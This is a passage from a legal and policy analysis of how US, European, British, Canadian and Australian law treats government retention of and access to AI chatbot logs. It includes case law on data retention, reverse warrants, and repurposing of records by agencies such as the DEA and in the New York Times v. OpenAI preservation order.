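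If the Act applies, the government needs stronger legal authority for more sensitive information. A subpoena is enough for a user's name, payment details and session times. For most other metadata, police need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. Police used such an order in *Carpenter*. For content, the Act's original text allows a subpoena or court order in some cases, but providers have generally insisted on a warrant since an appeals court required one for emails in 2010. The Congressional Research Service notes that police already appear to be seeking warrants under the Act for chatbot data.

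The Act also lets officials tell a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the request once, while they apply for legal authority to see them. This can save a suspect's chats without requiring a company to store everyone's, but only if officials suspect the person before the company deletes that person's chats.

#### Finding a user by prompt

In September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, federal investigators in a child exploitation case used a warrant to look for a ChatGPT user they knew only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about some conversations with ChatGPT that had nothing to do with the crime. In one prompt, the suspect asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

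The warrant identified the user by that prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025 and ChatGPT's responses. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's name, login details, session history, internet addresses and other identifying information for April. This appears to be the first known federal *reverse warrant* for chatbot data. A reverse warrant requires a company to identify the users who match a given place, phrase or prompt.

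This warrant was much narrower than, for example, a request for everyone who had asked about poison. The prompt was unusual, the suspect had already disclosed it, and the investigators also had the replies. They could expect to find one person, while the geofence in *Chatrie* was certain to catch people who happened to be nearby. The warrant also set the criteria in advance, so it avoided some of Jackson's objections to letting police choose whom to investigate further.

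To find one matching conversation, a company may have to search millions of others. Gorsuch considered Google's compelled search of its users' data a search by the government, even before police saw the results. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. If other courts apply that reasoning to prompts, even a request for conversations containing one distinctive sentence could fail. The Congressional Research Service found no binding federal decision on the question.

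### Testing a model statute

Consider an invented federal law with three clauses:

- **Retention.** Developers of the most capable AI models must keep complete interaction logs for one year and then delete them.
- **Regulator access.** A federal AI office may inspect the logs to check whether developers are meeting their safety duties.
- **Police access.** Police may obtain any log that is relevant to a criminal investigation.

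#### The retention clause

The retention clause has the best chance of surviving a court challenge. Legislatures have long required businesses to keep records about their customers, including the hotel registers in *Patel* and phone companies' billing records. When a company stores such records, the government is not obviously conducting a search. That could change if the law also required the company to scan the logs for crimes, because a private business can become the government's agent under the Fourth Amendment.

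A user might still argue that the clause is a seizure, meaning a meaningful interference with someone's control of their property. If the law makes the company keep a conversation she has deleted, she has lost one of the rights that led Gorsuch to treat Location History as Chatrie's own. But only Gorsuch took that approach in *Chatrie*, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to compulsory storage.

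The clause would also prevent companies from protecting users as Google did when it moved Location History onto users' devices. A chatbot company could no longer offer zero data retention or leave the only copy of a conversation on the user's phone. *Chatrie* does not forbid Congress from imposing this requirement. But Kagan's concern about a record that lets officials look back through someone's whole life would give challengers a strong argument, especially if the access clauses were loose.

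Congress could reduce the risk by setting different rules for different kinds of logs. If the clause covered only models that developers use internally, the companies would be the main ones able to object. Applying the same rule to consumer chats would affect many millions of people and invite the hardest constitutional challenge.

#### The regulator's clause

As written, the second clause would probably fail because it gives the company no opportunity for review and AI is unlikely to count as a closely regulated industry. The clause would probably satisfy *Patel* if it replaced "may inspect" with a power to issue subpoenas that a company could challenge before facing a penalty. The FRONTIER Act's power to obtain assessment records "on request" would need the same safeguard if Congress corrected the bill's penalty clause and attached a fine to refusal.

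That change would protect the company, but not necessarily its users. The hotel owners in *Patel* were defending their own records, and guests took no part. If users have constitutional rights in their chats, a subpoena to the developer may not be enough, because the users, who have the most to lose, would never know about it. The regulator could reply that officials usually need a warrant when they are looking for evidence of a crime, whereas it is checking the company's conduct. Courts have allowed some searches without individual suspicion for purposes other than criminal investigation, but nobody knows how they would treat millions of private conversations.

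The regulator would be in a stronger legal position if it collected less data. The random-sample audit described earlier would let an official check a developer's false-alarm rate without copying all the stored logs. If the regulator took a monthly copy of every chat, it would have to defend a scheme close to New York's collection of trip records, but with far more revealing data. Hiring a private auditor might not avoid the problem, since the auditor might count as the government's agent.

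The clause should also say how it fits with the Stored Communications Act. A federal regulator counts as a government body under that Act, so it may need a warrant for some chats unless Congress creates an exception. A state could not create that exception because federal law would override it.

#### The police clause

The third clause is the weakest. The government stretched the word "relevant" to cover the nation's phone records, and *Clapper* shows how a court might narrow it. Even a narrow reading would let police obtain chats without probable cause, which is hard to defend after *Chatrie*. Congress would do better to require a warrant for the text of conversations and let police use a subpoena or court order for basic account details. Police could still act without a warrant in an emergency, an exception the Supreme Court expressly preserved.

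Searches by prompt would need their own rule. A judge could approve the exact words and dates, limit how many accounts the company may identify, and later decide whether police may see more about any of those accounts. This would address Jackson's objection to the geofence procedure, but not the Fifth Circuit's objection to searching everyone's data.

The warrant rule should also apply to chats that the regulator already holds. Otherwise, the regulator could subpoena a chat to test a safety filter and then pass it to police, who would have needed a warrant to get it themselves.

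Finally, Congress would have to decide what happens when officials break these rules. Chatrie's convictions will probably stand because courts often admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Moalin's convictions also stood, but for a different reason. The Stored Communications Act allows some lawsuits for damages but does not require courts to exclude evidence merely because officials violated the Act. If Congress wanted to keep unlawfully obtained chats out of criminal trials, the safest course would be to write that into the statute.

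## What would European, British and Canadian law allow?

European law would probably allow a requirement to keep narrow logs from high-risk AI systems for six months, but forbid a requirement to keep everyone's chatbot conversations for a year. American courts have mostly considered when officials may obtain records, but since 2014 the EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on whether governments may make companies keep them. British law permits more than EU law, though its retention orders cannot cover content. Canada's Parliament is close to passing a metadata retention law, Bill C-22, that could apply to AI services but could not make them keep the text of chats.

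### When storage alone breaks the law

A 2006 EU directive required member states to make phone and internet companies keep metadata about all their customers for 6 to 24 months. The Court of Justice annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It held that storing the data interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even if no official ever looked at it. It treated official access as a further interference. The judges reasoned that the data, taken together, could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and that people might feel they were under constant surveillance.

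The judges accepted that fighting serious crime could justify keeping some data, but found the directive far too broad. It covered everyone, even people with no link to any crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. It set no objective limits on access and did not require a court or independent body to approve it.

In *Tele2/Watson* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a state may not require "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even with strict rules on access. The case concerned a Swedish law that made companies keep metadata for six months and a British law that let a minister order them to keep it for up to a year. The Court allowed states to require targeted retention, which covers people or places with an objective link to serious crime. Even then, police need prior approval from a court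 or independent body to access the data, except in urgent cases.

The 2015 American reform left phone records with the companies, which answered the main objection to the NSA's programme. But under *Tele2/Watson*, a law that required companies to keep everyone's records for the police would be unlawful even if the government never held a copy.

### The exceptions

Several governments told the Court that they could not protect their citizens under this rule. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned French and Belgian laws, the Court allowed more retention for more serious purposes:

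- **National security.** A state may make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data while it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be temporary, though the state may renew it, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.
- **Serious crime.** A state may require targeted retention. It may also make companies keep, for a limited time, the internet addresses from which all their customers connect. Authorities may order a "quick freeze" of data that a company already holds.
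- **Crime in general.** A state may make companies keep records of their customers' civil identity, such as the name on an account.

On the same day, in *Privacy International* (2020), the Court ruled that Britain could not make companies send everyone's metadata to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. The NSA had received its phone records in much the same way.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court held that the EU's general data protection law also forbids general and indiscriminate retention by companies that host online content. A national law on AI logs would therefore probably face a similar test, even though the earlier rulings rested on an EU directive about electronic communications. That directive probably does not cover chatbots, because they do not carry messages between people.

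Germany tried to comply with a narrower law, which required providers to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, and excluded emails and the websites people visited. In *SpaceNet* (2022) the Court still found the law too broad, because even a few weeks of call and location data can give a detailed picture of someone's life. The Court also refused to let governments treat serious crime as a threat to national security.

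In 2024 the Court became more flexible about internet addresses. A French agency was identifying people who shared copyrighted works illegally, using addresses that copyright owners' organisations collected and internet companies matched to names. The full Court accepted that a state could make companies keep internet addresses to fight any crime, provided they stored different kinds of data strictly separately, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's private life. The agency could usually obtain a name without a judge's approval. But it needed independent approval before linking the same person's name to the works for a third time, because a list of titles might reveal the person's politics or sexuality.

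That reasoning may soon apply more widely. On 3 September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an opinion on a Belgian retention law. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he thinks a state could require retention of everyone's traffic and location data if a "genuinely watertight separation" prevented their combined use. He thinks the Belgian law would still fail because it requires no such separation and lets companies decide some of what they keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

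The judgment will affect the European Commission's plans. The EU has had no common retention period since 2014. In a June 2025 roadmap on police access to data, the Commission said it would assess the case for new EU-wide rules, which could lead to a legislative proposal. If the judges agree with Szpunar, such a proposal could cover far more people's metadata than *Tele2/Watson* and *SpaceNet* seemed to permit.

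As the law stands, the rulings amount to five questions:

| Question | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Whose data? | People or places with an objective link to serious crime; everyone only during a serious threat to national security, or for less revealing data |
| Which data? | Names and internet addresses more readily than traffic and location data |
| How long? | No longer than strictly necessary, and a short period does not excuse keeping everyone's data |
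| For how serious a purpose? | The more the data reveal, the more serious the purpose must be |
| Who approves access? | Usually a court or independent body, in advance |

In a 2021 case from Estonia, the Court held that a public prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to the data for it.

### Strasbourg and Britain

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including Britain. It has been more willing than the EU's own court to accept bulk surveillance. *Big Brother Watch* (2021) concerned GCHQ's bulk interception of both message content and metadata, which Snowden had disclosed. The court held that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has "end-to-end safeguards".

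The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to searching them, reading them, and keeping or sharing the results. An independent body must therefore authorise the operation at the start. The agency must check at each stage that its actions are necessary and proportionate, an independent supervisor must oversee the operation, and people must be able to complain to an independent body afterwards.

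Britain's rules failed in three ways. A minister authorised the interception, instead of someone independent of the government. Warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms that analysts would use. Analysts also did not need prior internal approval to use search terms linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address.

These safeguards would suit a system in which an agency copied AI logs and searched them. The Strasbourg court has been stricter about laws that make companies keep everything. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), it found that 14 months of blanket phone metadata retention violated the right to private life. *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is closer to AI logs because it involved content. Russia required messaging services such as Telegram to keep users' messages for six months and metadata for a year, give the security services access to both, and help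 decrypt the messages. The court found that these requirements in combination were a violation. It did not decide whether a state could require companies to store content if police needed a warrant to read it.

#### The British rules

In October 2016, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the British intelligence agencies, ruled on their bulk collection of communications data. It found that the agencies had breached the Convention for more than a decade, until November 2015, because the government had kept the collection secret, published no rules for it and provided inadequate oversight. The tribunal considered the practice compatible with the Convention once the government had acknowledged it and published rules. The Court of Justice, by contrast, objected to the scale of the collection.

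The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 now governs both retention and bulk acquisition. A minister can order a telecommunications operator to keep metadata for up to 12 months, or issue a warrant that lets an intelligence agency obtain it in bulk. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve either decision. An independent office approves most police requests for retained data.

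In 2018 the High Court in London held that the retention power in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 was not general and indiscriminate, because a minister could order retention only where it was necessary and proportionate. But the judges found that the rules on access broke EU law, and the government changed them. Since Brexit, new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice no longer bind British courts, but the European Convention on Human Rights still applies.

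The Act could arguably reach chatbots, because it defines communications broadly enough to include signals between "a person and a thing". But a retention order could not require a company to keep content, which the Act defines to include attached data that reveal a message's meaning. A minister might therefore be able to make a chatbot company keep account details and session times, but not transcripts, summaries or a safety classifier's label for what someone wrote.

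### Two duties to keep AI logs

#### Six months for a high-risk system

The logs of the high-risk tool for ranking job applicants described earlier cover people who applied for particular jobs, not the whole population, and may hold little more than times, reference numbers and scores. Their purpose is to help find out whether the tool works properly and treats people fairly, so they may help the people they describe. For example, an applicant who suspects the tool marked her down for her age has little chance of proving it without the scores.

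The AI Act's logging duty is harder to defend on how long logs are kept, because it sets a minimum of six months, while the Court's rulings are about setting a maximum. EU data protection law does limit retention, since companies may not keep personal data longer than they need it, but it gives no number of months. Szpunar's criticism of Belgium also poses a problem for the AI Act, which lets companies decide much of what they log and how long to keep it beyond the minimum.

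A 2022 ruling on air travel offers some support, because it shows that the Court will sometimes accept keeping everyone's data for a limited time, for a specific activity. EU law required authorities to keep passengers' booking data for five years. The Court accepted that they could keep all passengers' data for the first six months, but held that after that they could not keep the data of passengers with no apparent link to terrorism or serious crime. The comparison with AI logs is loose, because that law dealt with grave threats at borders.

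Access depends on who is asking and why. A regulator checking whether the tool rejects older applicants can often work with scores and reference numbers, so it seems defensible to let the regulator request data by giving reasons, without going to a judge. Police looking for one applicant should expect to need independent approval.

Courts would therefore probably uphold the duty, especially if the technical standards keep the logs short. A standard that made companies store every CV and interview in full would be harder to defend. Logs of a model that only its developer uses would raise even fewer problems.

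#### A year of all consumer chats

Suppose an EU country required chatbot companies to keep every conversation for a year and let police read them only with a warrant. The law would cover everyone who used a chatbot, including people asking about an illness or a legal case. Companies would have to keep the content of these conversations, for more than five times as long as the ten weeks of metadata retention at issue in *SpaceNet*.

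A law requiring AI logs to include content might be invalid under the EU's Charter, whatever its purpose or benefits, because a law must respect the "essence" of a right. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the Data Retention Directive left the essence of privacy intact, partly because it did not give access to content. A year later, in *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises that essence.

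A government could reply that its police would need a warrant for each user and so would not have general access. That is a fair distinction, and neither *Schrems* nor *Podchasov* settles the point. The government could add that some companies already store chats for more than a year, but users can often delete those chats or choose a service that keeps none, and the law would remove both options.

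Even if the government won the argument about essence, the Court would probably still reject the law as general and indiscriminate retention. The national security exception would not clearly help, since the Court created it for traffic and location data and for temporary threats. Szpunar's approach would not clearly help either. A company can store internet addresses apart from location records, but a user may mention their job, diagnosis and home town in a single conversation, and no storage system can separate those details without destroying the conversation.

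EU law would leave governments some narrower options. They could require companies to keep account names and internet addresses, strictly separated, and order them to quickly preserve particular chats after an attack. But like an American preservation request, such an order saves only what the company still has, which might be nothing after a gap as long as the one before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

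A state might try to fill that gap by making companies keep the chats of users they had banned for planning violence. This would be targeted retention, but the government would have to show that a ban was objective evidence of a link to serious crime. A classifier's alarm alone would be poor evidence because it would flag many harmless people, and a human reviewer's written reasons would be better. The government would still have to justify keeping the content of the chats.

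### Canada's metadata bill

Bill C-22 would originally have let the Canadian government make companies keep metadata for up to a year, but the version the House of Commons passed on 18 June 2026 reduced this to six months. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and one of the bill's most persistent critics, reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) that the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December. The bill must return to the House because senators amended it.

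The bill itself does not require anyone to keep anything. Under the House's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, the cabinet would make regulations for "core providers", a group it would define later. The public safety minister could impose the same duties on any other electronic service provider through an order lasting up to two years. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, would have to approve the order, and the company generally could not reveal that the order existed.

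The regulations could cover only categories of metadata that the cabinet considered "essential" for effective and timely investigations. They could not require companies to keep anything that would reveal content, web browsing history or social media activity. To see the data, police would still need legal authority separate from the bill's retention power.

#### Could it cover AI services?

The bill plainly covers chatbots, because it defines an "electronic service" as one that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information by electronic means, and a chatbot does all of these. In *Surveillance By Design* (2026), Geist reports that government officials told senators in November that the bill could apply to AI services. But Global News reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser had described the companies concerned as "effectively cell phone companies, internet service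 providers".

The minister may have been describing which companies the government intended to regulate first, but the text does not limit the government to those companies. An AI company would have no duty to retain metadata until the cabinet listed its type of business or the minister issued an order. Geist (2026) writes in *Years of Uncertainty* that the government might need years to write all the regulations.

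If an order did reach a chatbot company, it could probably cover internet addresses, session times and perhaps the location of a user's device. It could not cover prompts, answers or summaries of them. It is less certain whether it could cover the websites an agent visits, because the agent does the browsing but the list of sites may reveal its user's interests. Message sizes are also a borderline case. The Canadian definition of transmission data, quoted by Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2*, includes a communication's size but excludes data that reveal its meaning. McDonald and Bar Or showed with encrypted chats that a detailed sequence of sizes can also reveal meaning.

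#### The arguments over retention

Police want a retention period they can rely on. In Global News' *Your metadata may be kept for a year under lawful access bill*, Richard Burchill, a senior officer in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, gave the example of a kidnapping. If a phone company keeps data for three days and police are a week into the investigation, the data are gone, even if a judge would have let police see them. One police chief told the House committee that two or three years would be ideal.

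Critics answer that police can already have companies save the data they need. Geist points out that an officer who reasonably suspects an offence can order a company to preserve existing computer data while the officer seeks a warrant or production order. The digital policy clinic CIPPIC wants targeted preservation orders to replace the bill's retention power. In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (2026), Geist proposes removing mandatory retention or, failing that, capping it at 30 days.

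Preservation orders would come too late in Burchill's example. A 30-day cap would cover his kidnapping case, but not crimes that victims report months later. The argument for six months therefore depends on how often investigations need metadata more than 30 days old, and how often that metadata changes the result. The Oversight Board asked similar questions about the American phone records.

The sharpest disagreement was over data that companies do not keep. Senator Colin Deacon proposed barring the government from demanding metadata that a provider did not otherwise collect. The bill's sponsor, Senator Baltej Dhillon, replied that useful information, such as the signals between a phone and a mast, may pass through a company's systems without the company collecting it for business. The Senate rejected Deacon's amendment by 38 votes to 32 (Geist, 2026, *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate*).

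This vote may matter more to AI companies than the number of months. A developer that offers zero data retention could not refuse an order on the ground that it keeps no session records. According to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026), Burchill told senators that metadata passes through every provider's systems, and that a company's claim that collection doesn't fit its business model "becomes problematic". The messaging service Signal has told both the Commons and Senate committees that it would leave Canada rather than weaken its service.

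Critics also expect a challenge under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people from unreasonable search or seizure. Lyn and colleagues argue that the bill turns companies into quasi-agents of the state, so compulsory storage amounts to a seizure without a warrant. Robert Diab, a law professor, told Global News that creating a record already interferes with privacy. The government disagrees. Shannon Hiegel, a public safety department official, told a House committee that a company's storage is not a seizure, because police obtain nothing until a judge authorises it. The justice department adds that each regulation would have to comply with the Charter.

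Canadian courts would start from a stronger presumption of privacy than American ones. In 2024 Canada's Supreme Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, which the American third-party doctrine would probably leave unprotected. But that case concerned police obtaining the addresses, so it does not decide whether requiring a company to store data is a seizure. The government opposes the Senate's most important amendment, which would help the bill in court by requiring the government to be satisfied that every duty it imposes is necessary and proportionate.

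#### The chatbot bill

Bill C-34 deals with AI chatbots directly, but it is mainly about how they behave. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content, and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules. The bill is before a House committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

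A regulator can hardly check whether a crisis protocol works without some record of the conversations that should have triggered it, even though a duty to have a protocol does not itself require companies to keep chats. A company might supply test results or a small sample instead of keeping every chat. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's effect on constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search or seizure among the rights involved. C-22's ban on requiring companies to retain content applies only to regulations and orders made under C-22, so it would not protect chats from a demand under C-34.

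## Were the records used only for the purpose they were collected for?

Governments often found new uses for records they already had. The US Drug Enforcement Administration collected phone records for drug cases and searched them in unrelated ones. The FBI could search foreign intelligence for evidence of ordinary crimes. Australian councils sought phone data to catch people who dumped rubbish. The NSA's phone records are a partial exception, because the FISA court limited use of the full collection to counterterrorism. Chats that OpenAI stored to run ChatGPT have become evidence in a copyright case. Lawyers and police have also used chatbot conversations in other civil and criminal cases.

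### A new meaning for "relevant"

In the Section 215 programme, the government stretched its legal power to collect records more than it stretched the purpose it used them for. From May 2006, it used the FBI's power to obtain relevant business records to supply the NSA with new call records every day. The FISA court approved this in secret after hearing only from the government.

According to the Oversight Board's history, reproduced in barnoldlaw (2014), the legal argument in the 2006 application relied heavily on the court's 2004 opinion approving another secret programme, the bulk collection of internet metadata. Nobody could have learned of either decision by reading the Patriot Act.

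The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board accepted that officials had acted in good faith but concluded, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, that the programme bore "almost no resemblance" to what Section 215 describes. In a later report, the Board noted that the court's interpretation of Section 215 met wider scrutiny only after the public learned of the programme. Two appeals courts have since rejected that interpretation.

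The permitted use of the records changed much less once the NSA had them. Searches of the full collection still had to start from a number with suspected terrorist links, and no published ruling extended them to investigations of drug dealing or tax evasion. Even the Moalin case was about money for an armed Islamist group.

The limit was weaker for search results. Analysts could search the corporate store for any foreign intelligence purpose, so they could later use a record that entered it through a terrorism search in an espionage inquiry, for example.

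### From drug cases to the Iran embargo

The DEA started collecting phone records in bulk in 1993, eight years before the NSA. It used a statute that lets it demand records "relevant or material" to a drug investigation without a judge's approval. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) describes how the programme worked and how its uses expanded.

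The DEA obtained records of all calls from the United States to selected countries over certain companies' networks. Each record gave both phone numbers, the date, time and length of the call, and the type of payment, but no names or content. The DEA regularly deleted records more than two years old. In each subpoena, the DEA assured the company that the data were for criminal investigations by the DEA and other federal drug enforcement authorities, and "shall be used for that purpose only".

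The DEA chose countries that had a "nexus to drugs", such as sources of illegal drugs or centres of drug-related money laundering. By 2012 it had extended the definition to countries where drug money supported terrorism.

The DEA also widened the searches it permitted. A DEA manager told the inspector general that before 2006 the agency took a "very hard line" against requests with no drug connection. After that, it sometimes let other federal agencies use the records in non-drug cases if they had a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was related to an active federal criminal investigation.

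One such search came to light through a prosecution for breaking the US trade embargo on Iran. Homeland Security investigators received an unsolicited email about an Iranian man seeking help to obtain electrical equipment. They requested a search for calls to his Iranian phone number, which led them to a man called Hassanshahi. The judge refused to exclude evidence they later found on his laptop, reasoning that the discovery was far enough removed from the phone search, and did not decide whether the DEA's collection was lawful.

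The government defended the search by citing an established rule that one agency may share lawfully obtained evidence with another, even for a different purpose. The FBI made the same argument when it asked the Justice Department to restart the programme in 2014. But the rule applies only if the first agency obtained the evidence lawfully, and nobody had properly examined whether the DEA had. The inspector general also pointed out that the search might have been inconsistent with the promise in the subpoenas.

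Attorney General William Barr approved the programme in January 1992 after a briefing, and the heads of the DEA and FBI signed an agreement on it that June. The inspector general found no written legal analysis from that time, and none from any period on whether the DEA could search the records for non-drug cases.

Government lawyers sometimes raised concerns. In 1999 the FBI and DEA discussed giving the FBI the whole collection for a separate programme unrelated to drugs. The FBI's general counsel wrote that the DEA's subpoenas were "legally defensible" but "founded on uncertain legal ground". A DEA lawyer then wrote a memorandum disputing that view, but it did not address important court decisions on exploratory subpoenas. The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI ever received the collection. In 2005 Justice Department lawyers persuaded the DEA to drop a different plan for exploratory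 subpoenas, but this did not prompt anyone to re-examine the phone programme.

The DEA and FBI said searches for non-drug cases were uncommon. The inspector general could not check this because the DEA had no automatic way to count them and had never audited the requests. In 2007, the DEA had told a congressional committee that requests had to be linked to drug trafficking, which was not always true.

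A practice called *parallel construction* made discovery by outsiders less likely. The DEA told investigators to keep the programme's results out of court papers and obtain the same information another way, such as by sending a phone company a new subpoena for one person's records. The inspector general saw nothing inherently wrong with this, since police often confirm confidential tips by other means. But some training materials said investigators could not share the results even with prosecutors, who must look for evidence the defence is entitled to see.

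From 2008 to 2013 the DEA also collected the details of everyone who bought a particular product or service from certain sellers, and again used the data in investigations with no apparent drug connection. The Justice Department suspended the phone collection in the summer of 2013. Since 2014 the DEA has instead sent companies lists of specific phone numbers, and the companies have searched their own records for them.

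### Foreign intelligence and ordinary crimes

The government collects messages under Section 702 without a warrant, to obtain foreign intelligence. The FBI receives some of them, and its rules long allowed agents investigating ordinary crimes, such as a fraud with no foreign connection, to search them for Americans' names, phone numbers or email addresses.

In November 2015 the FISA court approved this practice over the objections of an outside lawyer it had appointed to argue the other side. The judge noted that Congress had allowed agencies to keep and share evidence of crimes found in intelligence data. He also thought there was only a remote chance that such a search would produce messages for use in a case unrelated to national security.

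If that chance really was remote, agents would have lost little by giving up the searches. The statutory argument is also questionable, because permission to keep evidence found by accident does not clearly include permission to look for it.

Congress later narrowed the practice. In 2018 it required the FBI, in certain criminal investigations, to get a court order before reading the results of searches for Americans. In 2024 it banned searches intended solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions such as threats to life. These changes applied to searches that the rules had allowed, and the FBI's improper searches are a separate problem.

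### Littering and tree removal in Australia

Australia's 2015 retention law made phone and internet companies keep metadata for two years. Parliament tried to limit access without a warrant to about 20 named police, anti-corruption and security agencies, but other bodies continued to request data under an older law.

That law, section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 1997, allows disclosure when it is "required or authorised by or under law", so a council or regulator with a general power to demand documents could use that power to demand metadata. According to Communications Alliance (2019), an industry body for phone and internet companies, councils did so to deal with traffic offences, illegal tree removal, rubbish dumping and billposters.

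The evidence comes mainly from the companies. Communications Alliance's *Government Must Support Security Committee Recommendations and Repair the Data Retention Regime* (2020) lists many of the organisations that had asked for data, including Bankstown City Council, the Taxi Services Commission, Victoria's Institute of Teaching and the Veterinary Surgeons Board of Western Australia. The list is limited as evidence because it mixes these bodies with authorised police forces. Requests also did not always lead to disclosure, because companies sometimes no longer had the data. The companies also had a financial interest, since many of these bodies refused to pay for the work.

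Many of the organisations had obtained metadata before 2015. Computerworld's *Dozens more government agencies accessing metadata* explains that the new law was meant to exclude bodies such as the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, and the Taxi Services Commission. Parliament had failed to end their existing use of metadata. But the law also required companies to keep a standard set of records for two years, so these bodies could ask for data that a company might otherwise have deleted.

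The government reported that the number of agencies obtaining metadata had fallen from 63 to 20 in a year, but this was misleading because the figures left out requests under section 280. The retention law's requirement to consider privacy before authorising access also did not apply to those requests.

In October 2020, an Australian parliamentary committee concluded that section 280(1)(b) was a loophole, which the Department of Home Affairs had denied. The committee had asked councils and other organisations to justify their access to telecommunications metadata, and iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* reports that few replied and none convinced the committee. The Parliament of Australia's *Mandatory data retention improvements recommended* (2020) blamed the section's broad language and recommended repeal. The committee left the two-year retention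 period unchanged and rejected calls for warrants.

The government at the time never responded to the recommendations. In February 2023 its successor accepted nearly all of them (Dreyfus, 2023, *Government commits to significant metadata reform*) and promised to close the loophole. An amending law followed in 2025, but the summary in the Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) mentions no change to section 280.

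Civil litigants in Australia can also obtain some metadata. Parliament barred them from data that a company keeps only because the retention law requires it, but a court can order disclosure while the company also keeps the data for its own purposes. For example, if a company needs call records for six months to handle billing disputes, a litigant can seek them during those six months but not during the remaining 18 months of compulsory storage. If the company uses the records for seven years, a litigant can seek them throughout that time. The person the records describe may never find out, because the court usually notifies only the parties and the company.

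### The order to keep deleted chats

The most prominent new use of AI logs also came from a private lawsuit. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations joined the litigation. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT's answers reproduced their journalism, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of those answers.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (text reproduced in Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of copyright infringement (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal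 with news outlets*, 2025). Someone who had used ChatGPT to read a paywalled article, for instance, might be more likely to delete the conversation.

The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that built on OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect Enterprise or education customers (OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025)). Ordinary users therefore could no longer delete their chats permanently, while many large organisations still could.

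Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, asked to join the case and objected that the order created a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Belanger (2025) reports in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* that Hunt had learned of the order by chance in an online forum. Hunt argued that keeping only ChatGPT's outputs gave users little protection, since the answers often repeat the questions. He asked Judge Wang to exempt anonymous chats and conversations about medical, financial, legal and personal matters.

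Wang rejected his request in June. She wrote that he had not explained how ordering a private company to keep documents for a lawsuit could amount to mass surveillance, and added, "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency." She considered users' privacy rights a side issue that would delay the copyright case.

Wang was right that her order differed from the NSA programme, because the government received no copy and nobody searched the chats for suspects. But the order made a company keep the private conversations of a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Under the European approach, compulsory storage interferes with privacy even if nobody reads the data. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, was more worried about what would follow. She expected police and private litigants to start asking OpenAI for chats for "all sorts of purposes", as they already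 did with search histories.

District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the litigation, left the order in force later that month, Law360 reported. The parties eventually settled their dispute over the order, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to return to normal deletion for chats from 26 September onwards. OpenAI still had to preserve what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving outputs from accounts linked to dozens of websites the news organisations had named.

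OpenAI said in October 2025 that the chats from April to September were still in a separate system. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI had not given them to the news organisations. This use is narrow so far, but "legal obligations" could also include a search warrant from police investigating something else, and the settlement set no date for deleting the chats.

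### Twenty million conversations

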